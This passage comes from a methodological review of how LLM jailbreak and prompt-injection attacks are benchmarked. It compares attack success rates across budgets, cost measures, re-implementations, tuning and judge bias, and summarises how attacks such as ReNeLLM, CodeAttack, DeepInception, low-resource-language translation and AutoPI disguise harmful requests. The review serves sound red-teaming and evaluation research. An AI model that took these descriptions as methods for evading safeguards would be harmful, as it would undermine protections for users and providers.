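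Whether TAP or Best-of-N ranks higher depends on the budget. On HarmBench's 200 ordinary goals, with Llama 3.1 8B as the victim, TAP leads by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N leads by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls. TAP's early lead is too large to be chance. Best-of-N's later lead is nine goals and could be chance, but the same reversal appears on the 100 JailbreakBench goals when the rates are averaged over all five victims, as the table shows.

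| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
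| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it in a scenario such as a coding task, ranks first at every budget, so changing the budget doesn't change every method's rank.

The averages don't show how much the results differ between victims. On HarmBench with 100 calls, TAP beats Best-of-N 85% to 54.5% against GPT-4o, but loses 22.5% to 71% against gpt-oss-120b. Someone interested only in GPT-4o would choose TAP at either budget.

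Simple attacks did well. CodeAttack has only eight templates, so it makes at most eight calls, yet it averaged 90.7% on HarmBench. That was higher than every other attack's average with 100 calls, except ReNeLLM's. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the work of writing such templates.

He and colleagues gave all seven attacks that use a language model the same attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that none had the advantage of a stronger one. That makes the experiment partly a component comparison, and it may have weakened attacks such as PAIR, which normally uses a larger model. When they repeated the runs with Mistral-7B as the attacker model, their main conclusions held but some rankings changed. On JailbreakBench with 100 calls, Rainbow Teaming beats TAP by 77.2% to 71.6% with Qwen but loses by 66.4% to 68.8% with Mistral. These gaps are small, but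 papers base claims of superiority on gaps of this size.

He and colleagues also propose an attack, ReCode, which combines a rewriting step with random perturbation and coding templates. With a budget of 20 target calls on JailbreakBench, its success rate averaged 81% over five victim models, compared with 57% for ReNeLLM and 18% for Best-of-N. A budget of 20 calls puts Best-of-N at a disadvantage, as the paper's curves show. Developers can favour their own attack through their choice of budget, even when every attack gets the same one. Publishing success rates at several budgets, as He and colleagues did up to 20 calls, makes such a choice easier to spot, but their results don't show how the attacks would compare at 100 calls.

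### The arrangement of attempts

Two attacks can use the same number of target calls in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with rewriting, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request, on 50 goals against Vicuna 7B. In their first setup, DeepInception got one reply per goal, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 replies. In the second, DeepInception got five replies and rewriting ran a single search of up to five rounds.

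| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| First setup | 32% (1 reply) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 replies) |
| Second setup | 66% (5 replies) | 16% (one search, up to 5 replies) |

Rewriting went from leading DeepInception by 32 points to trailing it by 50. With 50 goals, both gaps are larger than the choice of goals would normally produce by chance, but Nguyen and colleagues ran each setup only once and claim no statistical significance.

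Equal budgets may not be the only cause of this, because rewriting went from 25 possible replies to five and also from five starting points to one. Each revision builds on the last, so a single search that begins badly may stay bad for all five rounds. Nguyen and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the two changes. An evaluator could separate them by adding a run with five searches of one round each, which also uses five replies.

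DeepInception's improvement is easier to interpret, because the attack sent the same prompt more often. If each reply had a 32% chance of success on every goal, five independent replies would succeed at least once on 85% of goals. The observed rate was 66%, as expected if some goals are much harder than others.

The same issue affects PAIR in Fair-ASR. PAIR normally splits its calls among 30 short conversations, whereas He and colleagues list up to 100 rounds, each following on from the victim's earlier reply. This may partly explain why PAIR gained so little from its later calls. A budget limits the number of calls, but how an attack divides them between fresh starts and revisions is part of the attack.

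### What to count

Target calls are a natural unit for search budgets when the victim is a hosted model, because every attack has to make them, outsiders can count them, and providers limit them. He et al. note that repeated adversarial requests can lead a provider to restrict or suspend an account, so attackers have reason to keep the number of calls low.

Target calls are a poor unit for measuring search when the attacker has the target model's weights. GCG generates no replies while it searches and only one at the end, so counting target calls would make it look extremely efficient, although Chao and colleagues found that it takes far more computing time than PAIR.

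Counting only target calls leaves out the work of the helper models, even for attacks that send only text, so He and colleagues counted attacker calls separately. The table gives the number of target calls each attack needed per goal to reach a given success rate on JailbreakBench with Llama 3.1 8B, along with the average number of attacker calls.

| Attack | To reach 60%: target calls | Attacker calls | To reach 90%: target calls | Attacker calls |
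|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

ReNeLLM needs few target calls because it rewrites and filters prompts before sending them to the target. If the filter finds that a rewritten prompt is no longer harmful, the attacker model writes another, up to ten times. Neither column includes the filter's calls, so the table understates how many calls ReNeLLM makes. Someone who can run the attacker model locally for free, but whose account for querying the target is closely watched, would choose ReNeLLM. Someone paying for every attacker call might prefer Rainbow Teaming.

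Nguyen and colleagues' version of the rewriting attack uses the victim model itself to rephrase prompts and check for refusals, so the two kinds of call overlap. Those calls would presumably count against the target-call budget under He and colleagues' definition, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't count them toward their equal limit of five replies.

An evaluator can put an attack's computation on one scale by adding up the FLOPs (the elementary arithmetic operations a processor performs) for the victim, the attacker model, the judge and any gradients. He et al. object that outsiders can't calculate FLOPs for a closed model whose size is secret, and that a single total treats a call that might get an account suspended the same as a call to the attacker's own computer.

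Both objections are sound for hosted models, but they are much weaker for a downloaded model, because its size is public, nobody can suspend the attacker, and computation is the attacker's main expense. FLOPs are also one of the few units in which GCG and PAIR can be compared. Evaluators should choose the unit, like the environment, based on the threat model, and where two resources are both scarce, they should report both.

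### Preparation before the test

Some attacks do much of their work before they see the first goal. Chu and colleagues report that AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write suffixes, took 1,324 minutes on their 160 questions. Writing the prompts took only about 40 of those minutes, and nearly all the rest was training. GCG took 2,162 minutes and trained nothing. If preparation costs $F$ and each goal then costs $c$, the cost per goal over $n$ goals is

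$$\frac{F}{n} + c.$$

AdvPrompter takes about eight minutes per question when its training time is spread over 160 questions, but well under a minute when it is spread over 10,000. GCG would still take about 13 minutes per question. Leaving out training time makes AdvPrompter look very fast, but an evaluator who includes it has to decide how many questions to spread it over.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) faced this problem in *AUTOPI* when they compared their own prompt-injection attack, AutoPI, with three others. They tested the attacks against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with tools carries out a user's task while reading text that may contain planted instructions. AutoPI involves no training. One version works through a catalogue of 132 injection techniques, and another repeatedly revises a hand-written injection that comes with the benchmark.

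Two of AutoPI's rivals need training before they attack. PIMiner builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Damianakis and Psounis limited each rival's total computation, including training, to the amount that AutoPI's catalogue version used on the whole benchmark, and let each make as many attempts as fit within that limit.

| Attack | Training, GPU-hours | Attempts allowed per scenario | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training | Success on first attempt | Success at equal cost |
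|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | about 78 | 41 | at least 4.7 | 42.6% | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, revising one injection | none | 601 | 0.6 | 10.4% | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | about 2 | 32 | 14.5 | 31.9% | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, catalogue | none | 529 | 0.6 | 10.4% | 42.9% |

The version of AutoPI that revises one injection beats PIMiner at equal cost, using only about three-quarters of the budget, but it was allowed nearly 19 times as many attempts. If each attempt is an email that a security team might notice, PIMiner's 57.3% from 32 attempts may be the more alarming result.

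The training compute to count for each Climbing the Hill attempt depends on how often people use the trained attacker. Damianakis and Psounis spread an estimated 78 GPU-hours, based on one stage of training, over the roughly 99,000 attempts the attacker made on two benchmarks, which adds about 2.8 GPU-seconds to each. Over a million attempts, it would add 0.3. Counting all 78 GPU-hours against this one benchmark would exceed the entire budget of about 51 GPU-hours (AutoPI's 305,400 attempts at 0.6 GPU-seconds each) and leave Climbing the Hill with no attempts. Someone who downloads the released attacker does no training, so the training compute counted for them should be zero.

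Preparation also gives an attack information, which compute figures don't measure. PIMiner's library was built on AgentDojo scenarios with the same victim model, so it contained information about both. The two GPU-hours in the table cover only the computation. On IPI Arena, a second benchmark, PIMiner's library came from 20 of the 41 scenarios. PIMiner succeeded on 16 of the 41 and AutoPI's catalogue version on 14, but on the 21 scenarios that weren't used for the library, AutoPI succeeded on ten and PIMiner on nine. These differences are far too small to rank the attacks, but excluding scenarios used in an attack's preparation is better than penalizing the attack for having used them.

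People compiled AutoPI's catalogue of techniques and wrote the injection that it revises on AgentDojo, but none of that work is counted as training. AutoPI used the same injection on IPI Arena, where the original version worked on none of the 41 scenarios. A comparison is still unfair if it counts one attack's learning from examples but doesn't count the hand-written examples given to another, and GPU-hours can't measure by how much. Evaluators can at least list the materials each attack starts with and where they came from.

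### A curve in place of a cut-off

A success rate measured at one budget leaves out a lot, even when every attack has the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues' unaltered requests succeeded on 50% of goals within 100 replies, but two very different models could have produced that number. In the invented figures below, Model A complies with each request in 0.7% of replies, while Model B complies with half the requests in 5% of replies and never complies with the others.

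| | 10 replies | 100 replies | 400 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7% | 50% | 94% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Model A will eventually comply with nearly any request, but Model B will never fulfil some requests, however often someone asks. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show this difference.

Such a curve also removes the need for a common stopping rule. Let $T_i$ be the number of the attempt on which an attack first succeeds with goal $g_i$, or infinity if it never succeeds. The height of the curve at budget $b$ is the share of goals with $T_i \le b$. PAIR stops at its first success, and later attempts could not change $T_i$. CodeAttack runs out of templates after eight calls, so its curve is flat from there on. Best-of-N continues until it succeeds or reaches the limit. A reader can still compare all three at any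 budget. With only one number per attack, an evaluator would have to cut Best-of-N off at eight calls or extend CodeAttack to 100 calls.

The argument depends on the attack correctly detecting its own success. PAIR stops when its judge labels an attempt successful, so a false positive ends the search too early. That is a weakness of the pipeline and should show in its curve. An evaluator who stops PAIR only when the final judge labels an attempt successful gives it a better stopping rule than its own.

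The best settings for some attacks also depend on the budget. A GCG run configured for 500 steps may have a worse suffix at step 50 than a 50-step search with suitable settings would find. PAIR has the same problem because it runs conversations in parallel, so the first five calls of a 90-call run may be five opening prompts with no revisions. For attacks like these, the low-budget end of the curve should come from separate runs, each configured for its own budget.

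Evaluators who record every attempt can plot the same results against any measure of resource use, such as target calls, attacker calls or GPU time, without running anything again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. Damianakis and Psounis plot success against attempts and change each line from solid to dashed where the attack exceeds its equal-cost budget, so readers can see both attempts and cost in one figure.

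When one curve lies above another everywhere, the ranking doesn't depend on the budget. In Fair-ASR, this holds for ReNeLLM's results when the budget is counted in target calls, but not when it is counted in attacker calls. The curves for TAP and Best-of-N cross at about 30 calls on average, so TAP is the greater threat to a provider that suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests, and Best-of-N to one that never suspends accounts.

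## Whether a pipeline has been run as its authors intended

He and colleagues plotted curves for their own versions of TAP and Best-of-N. Published attacks come with different software, and some come with none, so evaluators usually rewrite them to fit one system. A rewrite can accidentally change an attack. Evaluators who want to compare native pipelines, meaning attacks with all their authors' own parts and settings, must first show that their rewrites are faithful to the originals.

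Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, automated the rewriting and measured how much the copies differed from the originals. They rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from their papers alone.

### From a paper to a running attack

Three language models do the rewriting. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and any published code, then writes a specification listing the attack's steps, prompts, parameters and default values. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) turns the specification into a program. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and reports every difference. The coder revises the program and the auditor checks it again until no differences remain or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

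The specification has to separate the attack from the code its authors used to evaluate it. Fang and colleagues treat restarts, retries and candidate selection as part of the attack, because these change how often it succeeds. They leave the final scoring to the shared system.

They then test each copy with the paper's benchmark, victim model and parameters, and with the same judge where feasible. If a paper reports several setups, they use the one in its main table with the most recent GPT model. They subtract the published success rate from the new one. If the new rate is more than 10 points lower, another coding agent looks for the cause and attempts one repair, which they keep unless it lowers the success rate further.

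Finally, they run all 30 attacks in one shared program against ten victim models, using goals from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. Each attack keeps its own parameters and budget.

Testing an attack under its paper's settings first makes its harness results easier to interpret. For example, TAP scored 0% against GPT-5.1 in the harness. The same copy had earlier scored 86% against GPT-4o under the paper's settings, where the published rate was 94%, so the newer victim is a likelier explanation for the 0% than a broken copy.

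### Errors that cancel

Write $\Delta_i$ for the rebuilt success rate of attack $i$ minus its published one. Fang and colleagues report

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\Delta_i = +0.26 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}|\Delta_i| = 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

The paper's abstract gives only the first figure, which makes the copies look almost perfect. But overshoots and shortfalls cancel in that average. Fourteen copies beat their published rates by a total of 92.5 points, and another 14 fell short by a total of 84.8. The remaining 7.7 points, spread over 30 attacks, give the +0.26. The second figure ignores the direction of each error, so it shows how far a typical copy is from its original. (Three of the printed differences don't match the success rates beside them, and recomputing them raises the 5.7 to 5.9.)

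The deviations range from −16 to +20 points. The table shows some of the largest, along with those for a few attacks from earlier comparisons.

| Attack | Victim model | Published | Rebuilt | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
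| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42.0% | +0.4 |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. SCP and JailExpert both attacked GPT-4 on AdvBench goals. SCP leads by about 16 points in the published figures, but JailExpert leads by 10 points in the rebuilt ones. A mean deviation near zero does not prevent such reversals, because comparing two attacks depends on the difference between their individual errors.

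The repair step also pushes the average upward. Fang and colleagues repaired six attacks that had fallen well short, and report that the mean gap for those six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. They did not repair any that overshot. Without the repairs, the overall mean would have been roughly −1.5 to −2 points, which is still small. More seriously, a copy stronger than its original is accepted without further checks, even though it is just as unfaithful as one that is too weak.

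The rule for failed calls may also cause overshoot. If a call to a language model keeps failing, the system leaves that goal out of the success rate. That is reasonable for a network fault, but some providers also return an error when a filter blocks a prompt. Leaving out a blocked goal removes a failure that He and colleagues, for example, would have counted.

Results can differ from the original paper's even when the pipeline has been copied correctly. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that an attack's success rate can drop by up to 30 points when a prompt has to succeed on more than one attempt, so many recorded successes are partly luck, and two runs of identical code could give different results. Hosted models may also have changed since the original experiments. Fang and colleagues changed the judge for three attacks, using GPT-4o where the original papers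 used humans.

Rerunning the authors' code today, on the same goals, would separate these causes from copying errors. Fang and colleagues did this for Past Tense, an attack that rephrases a request as a question about the past, but on only three requests. The original and the copy succeeded on the same two, though the copy needed three rewrites where the original needed one. Their slides for the ICML 2026 conference explain that official code comes with its own dependencies, prompts, judge and log format, so its results aren't comparable across attacks. That is a good reason not to build a benchmark from official code, but it doesn't explain why they compared most copies with a published percentage instead of a fresh run of the original.

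### What the authors' code adds

Fang and colleagues built two copies of each of five attacks, one from the attack's paper alone and one from the paper and its authors' code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the average reported in the papers was 77.0%.

Code added about 5 points for both EquaCode, which presents a request as equations and a program to complete, and ABJ, which presents the request as material to analyse. It added about 35 points for SATA-MLM, which masks a key word and has the model fill it in, and 49 for GTA, which plays out a game-theory scenario over several turns.

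Fang and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to low-level details that the papers left vague. The code contained longer descriptions of the roles the model should play and stricter rules for the format of its output. It also specified default values, how the program assembles prompts, and what happens after a failed attempt. An evaluator working from the text alone would have had to guess these details, and the guesses roughly halved GTA's success rate.

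Using the code made the attacks stronger, but the copies' average went from 10.5 points below the published one to 9.3 above, which is only slightly closer. Subtracting the reported gains from the rates in the main table suggests that the copy made without the code was nearer to the published rate on every attack but GTA, four of the five. Part of the overshoot comes from Fang and colleagues' choice of attacks, which included those with the largest gains over their papers. But they also say that the SATA-MLM copy has stronger retries and focuses more consistently on the main masked word. If those are improvements on the original, the 88% measures a new version of the attack.

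A paper and its code can also differ, and evaluators must then decide which one defines the native pipeline. During the main build, the specification takes priority, and the auditor consults the code only where the specification is unclear. During a repair, the agent is instructed to follow the code, so the definition of a faithful copy changes for the attacks that scored too low. If the aim is to reproduce a published number, following the code is usually better, because the code presumably produced that number, unless it has changed since.

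Even correct attack code may not be enough to reproduce a published result. The copy of ISA, an attack that rewrites a request to disguise its intent, stayed 16 points below the published rate after the repair, although its core logic already matched the original. Fang and colleagues suspect the system message, the default maximum reply length and the formatting of prompts between the attack's two steps. Some of these settings belong to the environment, and an evaluator who gets them slightly wrong can easily mistake the resulting shortfall for a fault in the copy.

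### ReNeLLM and the fixed temperature

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) introduced the ReNeLLM attack, whose published score against GPT-4 was 58.9%. Fang and colleagues' copy of the attack scored 72.4%.

Fang and colleagues inspected this copy and three others by hand, scoring each from 0 to 2 on eight criteria, including control flow, search budget, prompts and parameters. ReNeLLM's copy scored 13 out of 16 and passed. Its prompts matched the original's nearly word for word, and its search budget, selection rule and stopping rule also matched. One deduction was for fixing the temperature at 0.5, whereas the original samples a new temperature for each call.

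Nobody has tested whether the temperature accounts for the extra 13.5 points. Varied temperatures produce some conservative rewrites and some erratic ones, and whether that helps or hurts may depend on the victim model. The gap could also come from chance or from a change in GPT-4. Running the copy several times on the same goals, with and without varied temperatures, would show how much the temperature matters.

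The inspection scores don't predict the deviations either. The copy of TrojFill scored 15 out of 16, but its rate was 9.5 points below the one reported in its paper. The copy of ABJ had the lowest score of the four, 12, partly because it replaced a helper model that was no longer available, yet its rate was within five points of its paper's.

Another experiment shows how much ReNeLLM's rate depends on the system that rebuilds it. Fang and colleagues replaced the planner, coder and auditor one at a time with Kimi K2.5, and also tried removing the planner or the auditor.

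| Setup that rebuilt ReNeLLM | Success rate | Distance from the published 58.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.4% | 13.5 |
| Kimi as auditor | 66.0% | 7.1 |
| Kimi as coder | 64.0% | 5.1 |
| No planner | 58.0% | 0.9 |
| No auditor | 56.0% | 2.9 |
| Kimi as planner | 54.0% | 4.9 |

Fang and colleagues describe the lower success rates as losses and take them as support for the standard setup. But the standard copy's rate is the furthest from the published one, and the rate of the copy made without a planner is the closest. This shows that a higher success rate is poor evidence of fidelity. A matching rate isn't enough by itself either, since two mistakes could have cancelled out, so the copy without a planner isn't necessarily more faithful.

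### Tuning by MLCommons

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve attacks that MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, implemented to test eight open models. It reports results for eleven of the attacks. The researchers chose settings for each attack by experiment, drawing on the options its authors had documented.

For each attack, they list the documented options and try a range of them on about 15 development prompts, roughly one for each type of harm. They send the attack prompts to Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and people and language models judge the replies. They keep the settings with the highest success rates across the three models. The final results exclude the development prompts, so chance successes on those prompts don't inflate them.

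Fifteen prompts is a small basis for the choice, however. Suppose one setting truly succeeds 50% of the time and another 40%. Even if all 45 replies per setting were independent, the worse one would come out ahead about one time in six. The procedure also favors attacks with more documented variants, since it can pick the best of ten for one attack but can't tune another that has a single recommended setting. MLCommons keeps the attacks and their settings secret so that developers can't train against them, which means outsiders can't check how even the tuning was.

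The benchmark also changes how an attack runs if it normally refines its prompts using its victim's replies. The tested models receive only finished prompts, one at a time, so such an attack has to refine its prompts against a different model, and the benchmark measures how well they transfer. To keep this fair to the tested models, Maple, Yucel and colleagues meant to exclude from testing any model that had helped to make or tune the attacks. They found afterwards that one of the tested models, Qwen2.5-7B, had done both. They calculate that removing the one attack that used Qwen to write prompts wouldn't change Qwen's grade, but this doesn't account for the tuning, which could have affected every attack.

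When an attack produces an invalid or incomplete prompt, MLCommons substitutes a valid one from another attack in the same category, which can raise the measured success rate. A hypothetical attack that produces valid prompts for 80% of requests and succeeds on half of those has a true rate of 40%. If a second attack fills in the rest and also succeeds half the time, the combined rate is 50%, which describes neither attack. The substitution does less harm here than it would in a comparison of attacks, because the benchmark is meant mainly to grade models and reports attack results only by category. But its category averages, such as 35.7% for role-play and templates, aren't success rates for any attack as published.

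Maple, Yucel and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates. They point to different definitions of success, newer victim models and poor transfer, all plausible explanations. Checking each attack under its own paper's settings, as Jailbreak Foundry does, would have helped to rule out faulty copies of the attacks.

### Old defaults on new victims

Jailbreak Foundry runs each attack with its published settings, whereas MLCommons tunes the settings first. The choice matters most when the victim model is newer than the attack, because the published settings may suit a model that few people still use.

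In the Jailbreak Foundry harness, success rates against GPT-5.1 range from 0% to 94%. TAP and DeepInception, both from 2023, score 0%, while the two versions of JAIL-CON, from 2025, score 90% and 94%. These results don't show whether the older ideas have stopped working or their settings no longer suit the target model.

The same doubt applies to a broader pattern in these results. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts using the victim's replies average 71.5%, and attacks that sample prompts independently average 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reverses, with the first group averaging 26.8% and the second 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when a model's refusals are informative. But two of the five attacks in the independent group are the versions of JAIL-CON. The other three average about 23.5% on GPT-5.1, so the reversal depends on JAIL-CON.

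In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 settings of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the victim model a made-up code and then sends the request in it. The setting that worked best on Mistral-7B succeeded on 81% of goals with that model but on only 1% with Llama 3.1 8B, where other settings reached 17%. An evaluator who used Mistral's best setting as the default would have concluded that the attack hardly works on Llama.

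Their figures also offer some support for tuning on several models at once, as MLCommons does. The setting with the highest average over their three victim models scores 70% on Mistral-7B, 13% on Llama 3.1 8B and 52% on Qwen3-0.6B. Each score is at most 11 points below that model's best, although the same goals were used to choose the setting and to score it.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran PAIR on Mistral-7B in nine configurations, combining three styles of instruction with one, two or three rounds. The best configuration had a 69% success rate, and the average was 39.7%. Part of that gap arises because more rounds allow more attempts. With three rounds each, the styles scored 53%, 55% and 69%, so the choice of style alone changed the result by up to 16 points.

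If every attack is run with its published defaults, anyone can repeat the comparison, and evaluators can't favour an attack by working harder on it. The results also show how an attack performs when someone downloads it and runs it unchanged, as many attackers presumably do.

An attack's default settings are often tuned on a particular victim model, much as a GCG suffix is. To measure GCG's success rate on Llama 3, an evaluator would rerun the search on Llama 3 rather than reuse a suffix found for Vicuna. Similarly, if an attack's authors chose its settings by trying several on GPT-4, repeating that trial on the new victim is arguably closer to what they intended than copying the values. But papers seldom describe the trial in enough detail to repeat, so the evaluator has to design one, and the tuned attack is then partly the evaluator's work.

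Defaults are least fair when one attack is new and the other is old. The figures below are invented.

| | Published settings | Tuned on the new victim |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack, set up for an older victim | 30% | 55% |
| Newer attack, set up for this victim | 50% | 52% |

With published settings, the newer attack wins by 20 points, but only because its authors had already tuned it on this victim model. When both attacks are tuned equally, the older one is slightly ahead. Papers that introduce an attack are prone to this problem because their authors tune their own method and may run competing attacks without further tuning.

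Equal tuning is therefore the fairer choice for ranking attacks on a victim that is newer than some of them. Every attack must be tuned with the same development goals, the same number of settings tried and the same victims. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best setting shows what a determined attacker can achieve, but they want papers to report the average over all settings as well, because finding a setting with a high success rate may take a long search. Publishing the result at the default settings beside the tuned one would serve a similar purpose with little extra work.

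Tuning also uses up attempts. At 45 replies per setting, trying 20 settings takes 900 target calls before the attack is run on any goal. Someone attacking a hosted model whose provider suspends suspicious accounts could not tune on it that way. They would have to tune on their own model and hope the settings transfer, or use the defaults.

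## Why one judge can favour some attacks

Evaluators can reproduce two attacks faithfully, tune them equally and still get misleading scores if the judge makes different mistakes on each attack's responses. Using one judge for both doesn't prevent this, because the attacks' native pipelines elicit different kinds of text from the victim model. An attack that sends its requests in Zulu may get a translation, one that sets the request inside a novel gets a story, one that presents it as a programming task gets code, and a GCG suffix sometimes produces broken text. A judge that is accurate on plain English answers may do badly on any of these.

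Suppose an attack sends the limerick request in Zulu, and the victim model mistakes it for a translation exercise. It replies, "Write a limerick about a lighthouse." The reply contains neither a limerick nor a refusal, so a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts it as a success. GCG sends the request in English, so it would seldom gain a false success this way.

### From error rates to a measured success rate

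A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. Let $a$ be an attack's true success rate, with one response per goal. Real successes make up a share $a$ of the responses and add $\text{TPR} \times a$ to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining $1-a$ and add $\text{FPR} \times (1-a)$. The expected success rate is therefore

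$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet on average it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. We can calculate the judge's error rates on each system from these figures. The table assumes 100 responses per system, of which 50 are real successes.

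| | TPR | FPR | Successes missed | Failures passed | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 90% | 30% | 5 | 15 | 60% |
| Second system | 76% | 16% | 12 | 8 | 46% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but its mistakes mostly add successes to the first system's count and remove them from the second's. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference.

The same arithmetic applies to two attacks on one system. If the judge treats attack A's responses as in the first row and attack B's as in the second, A's measured rate is $30 + 0.6a$ and B's is $16 + 0.6a$, in percentage points. A's measured rate is therefore 14 points higher when their true success rates are equal, and A would tie with B even if its true success rate were 23 points lower.

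If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both attacks, and TPR is higher than FPR, the ranking stays the same but the measured gap shrinks. In this example, a real lead of 10 points would appear as 6.

Some direct evidence suggests that the form of a response affects the verdict. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took responses that a judge had correctly marked as harmful and presented the same text as dialogue from a novel. Three small chat models acting as judges reversed their verdicts on 41% to 60% of these responses, whereas HarmBench's trained classifier reversed 1.5%. A judge like one of those chat models could therefore miss about half the real successes of an attack that elicits stories, while still counting those of an attack that elicits plain answers.

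Other forms of answer raise the measured success rate. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) introduces JARGON, an attack that elicits long, scholarly answers. Compared with human raters, language-model judges overstated its success rate by about 25 points on GPT-5 and 15 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, although the paper warns of the opposite error, that judges may overlook harmful content in such answers.

### Eight attacks and three judges

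Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 AdvBench requests as goals, and scored the results with three judges. The first was keyword matching, which looks only for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

The third was Qwen3-30B, which followed the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to give low scores to answers with no useful content. It decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The published criteria combine these as

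$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. The criteria treat a response with nothing relevant in it as a refusal, so a bare translation of the request should score zero.

The table gives success rates averaged over the three victim models. The low-resource-language attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the replies back into English. The in-context attack places 20 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request.

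| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The low-resource-language attack ranks first under two judges and last under the third. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses to this attack that the fine-tuned classifier had scored, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40, more than half, were translations and therefore false successes.

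However, the review doesn't confirm the 2.7%. It covered one response per request, and Qwen3-30B may have scored a reply in a different one of the four languages. Qwen3-30B may also have missed real successes among the other 19 responses.

It is harder to say which judge is right about DeepInception, which elicits fiction. The fine-tuned classifier found no successes in 150 cases, and Qwen3-30B found 56. The classifier may miss harmful content in stories, or Qwen3-30B may count stories that contain nothing usable as successes. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, the judge should give the higher score when in doubt, which makes the second explanation plausible. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the responses, so nobody can calculate either judge's TPR or FPR on any of the attacks.

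Some of the disagreement between judges comes from their different rules for handling multiple responses. Four of the attacks (low-resource languages, PAP, rewriting and PAIR) produced several responses per goal. Keyword matching counted a success if any response passed. The classifier judged one response, which a separate scoring model picked. Qwen3-30B scored every response and kept the highest score. The columns for these four attacks therefore reflect each judge's selection rule as well as its judgments. The paper states that all three judges worked from the same set of responses, but acknowledges that the thesis behind it doesn't fully specify which ones each judge received.

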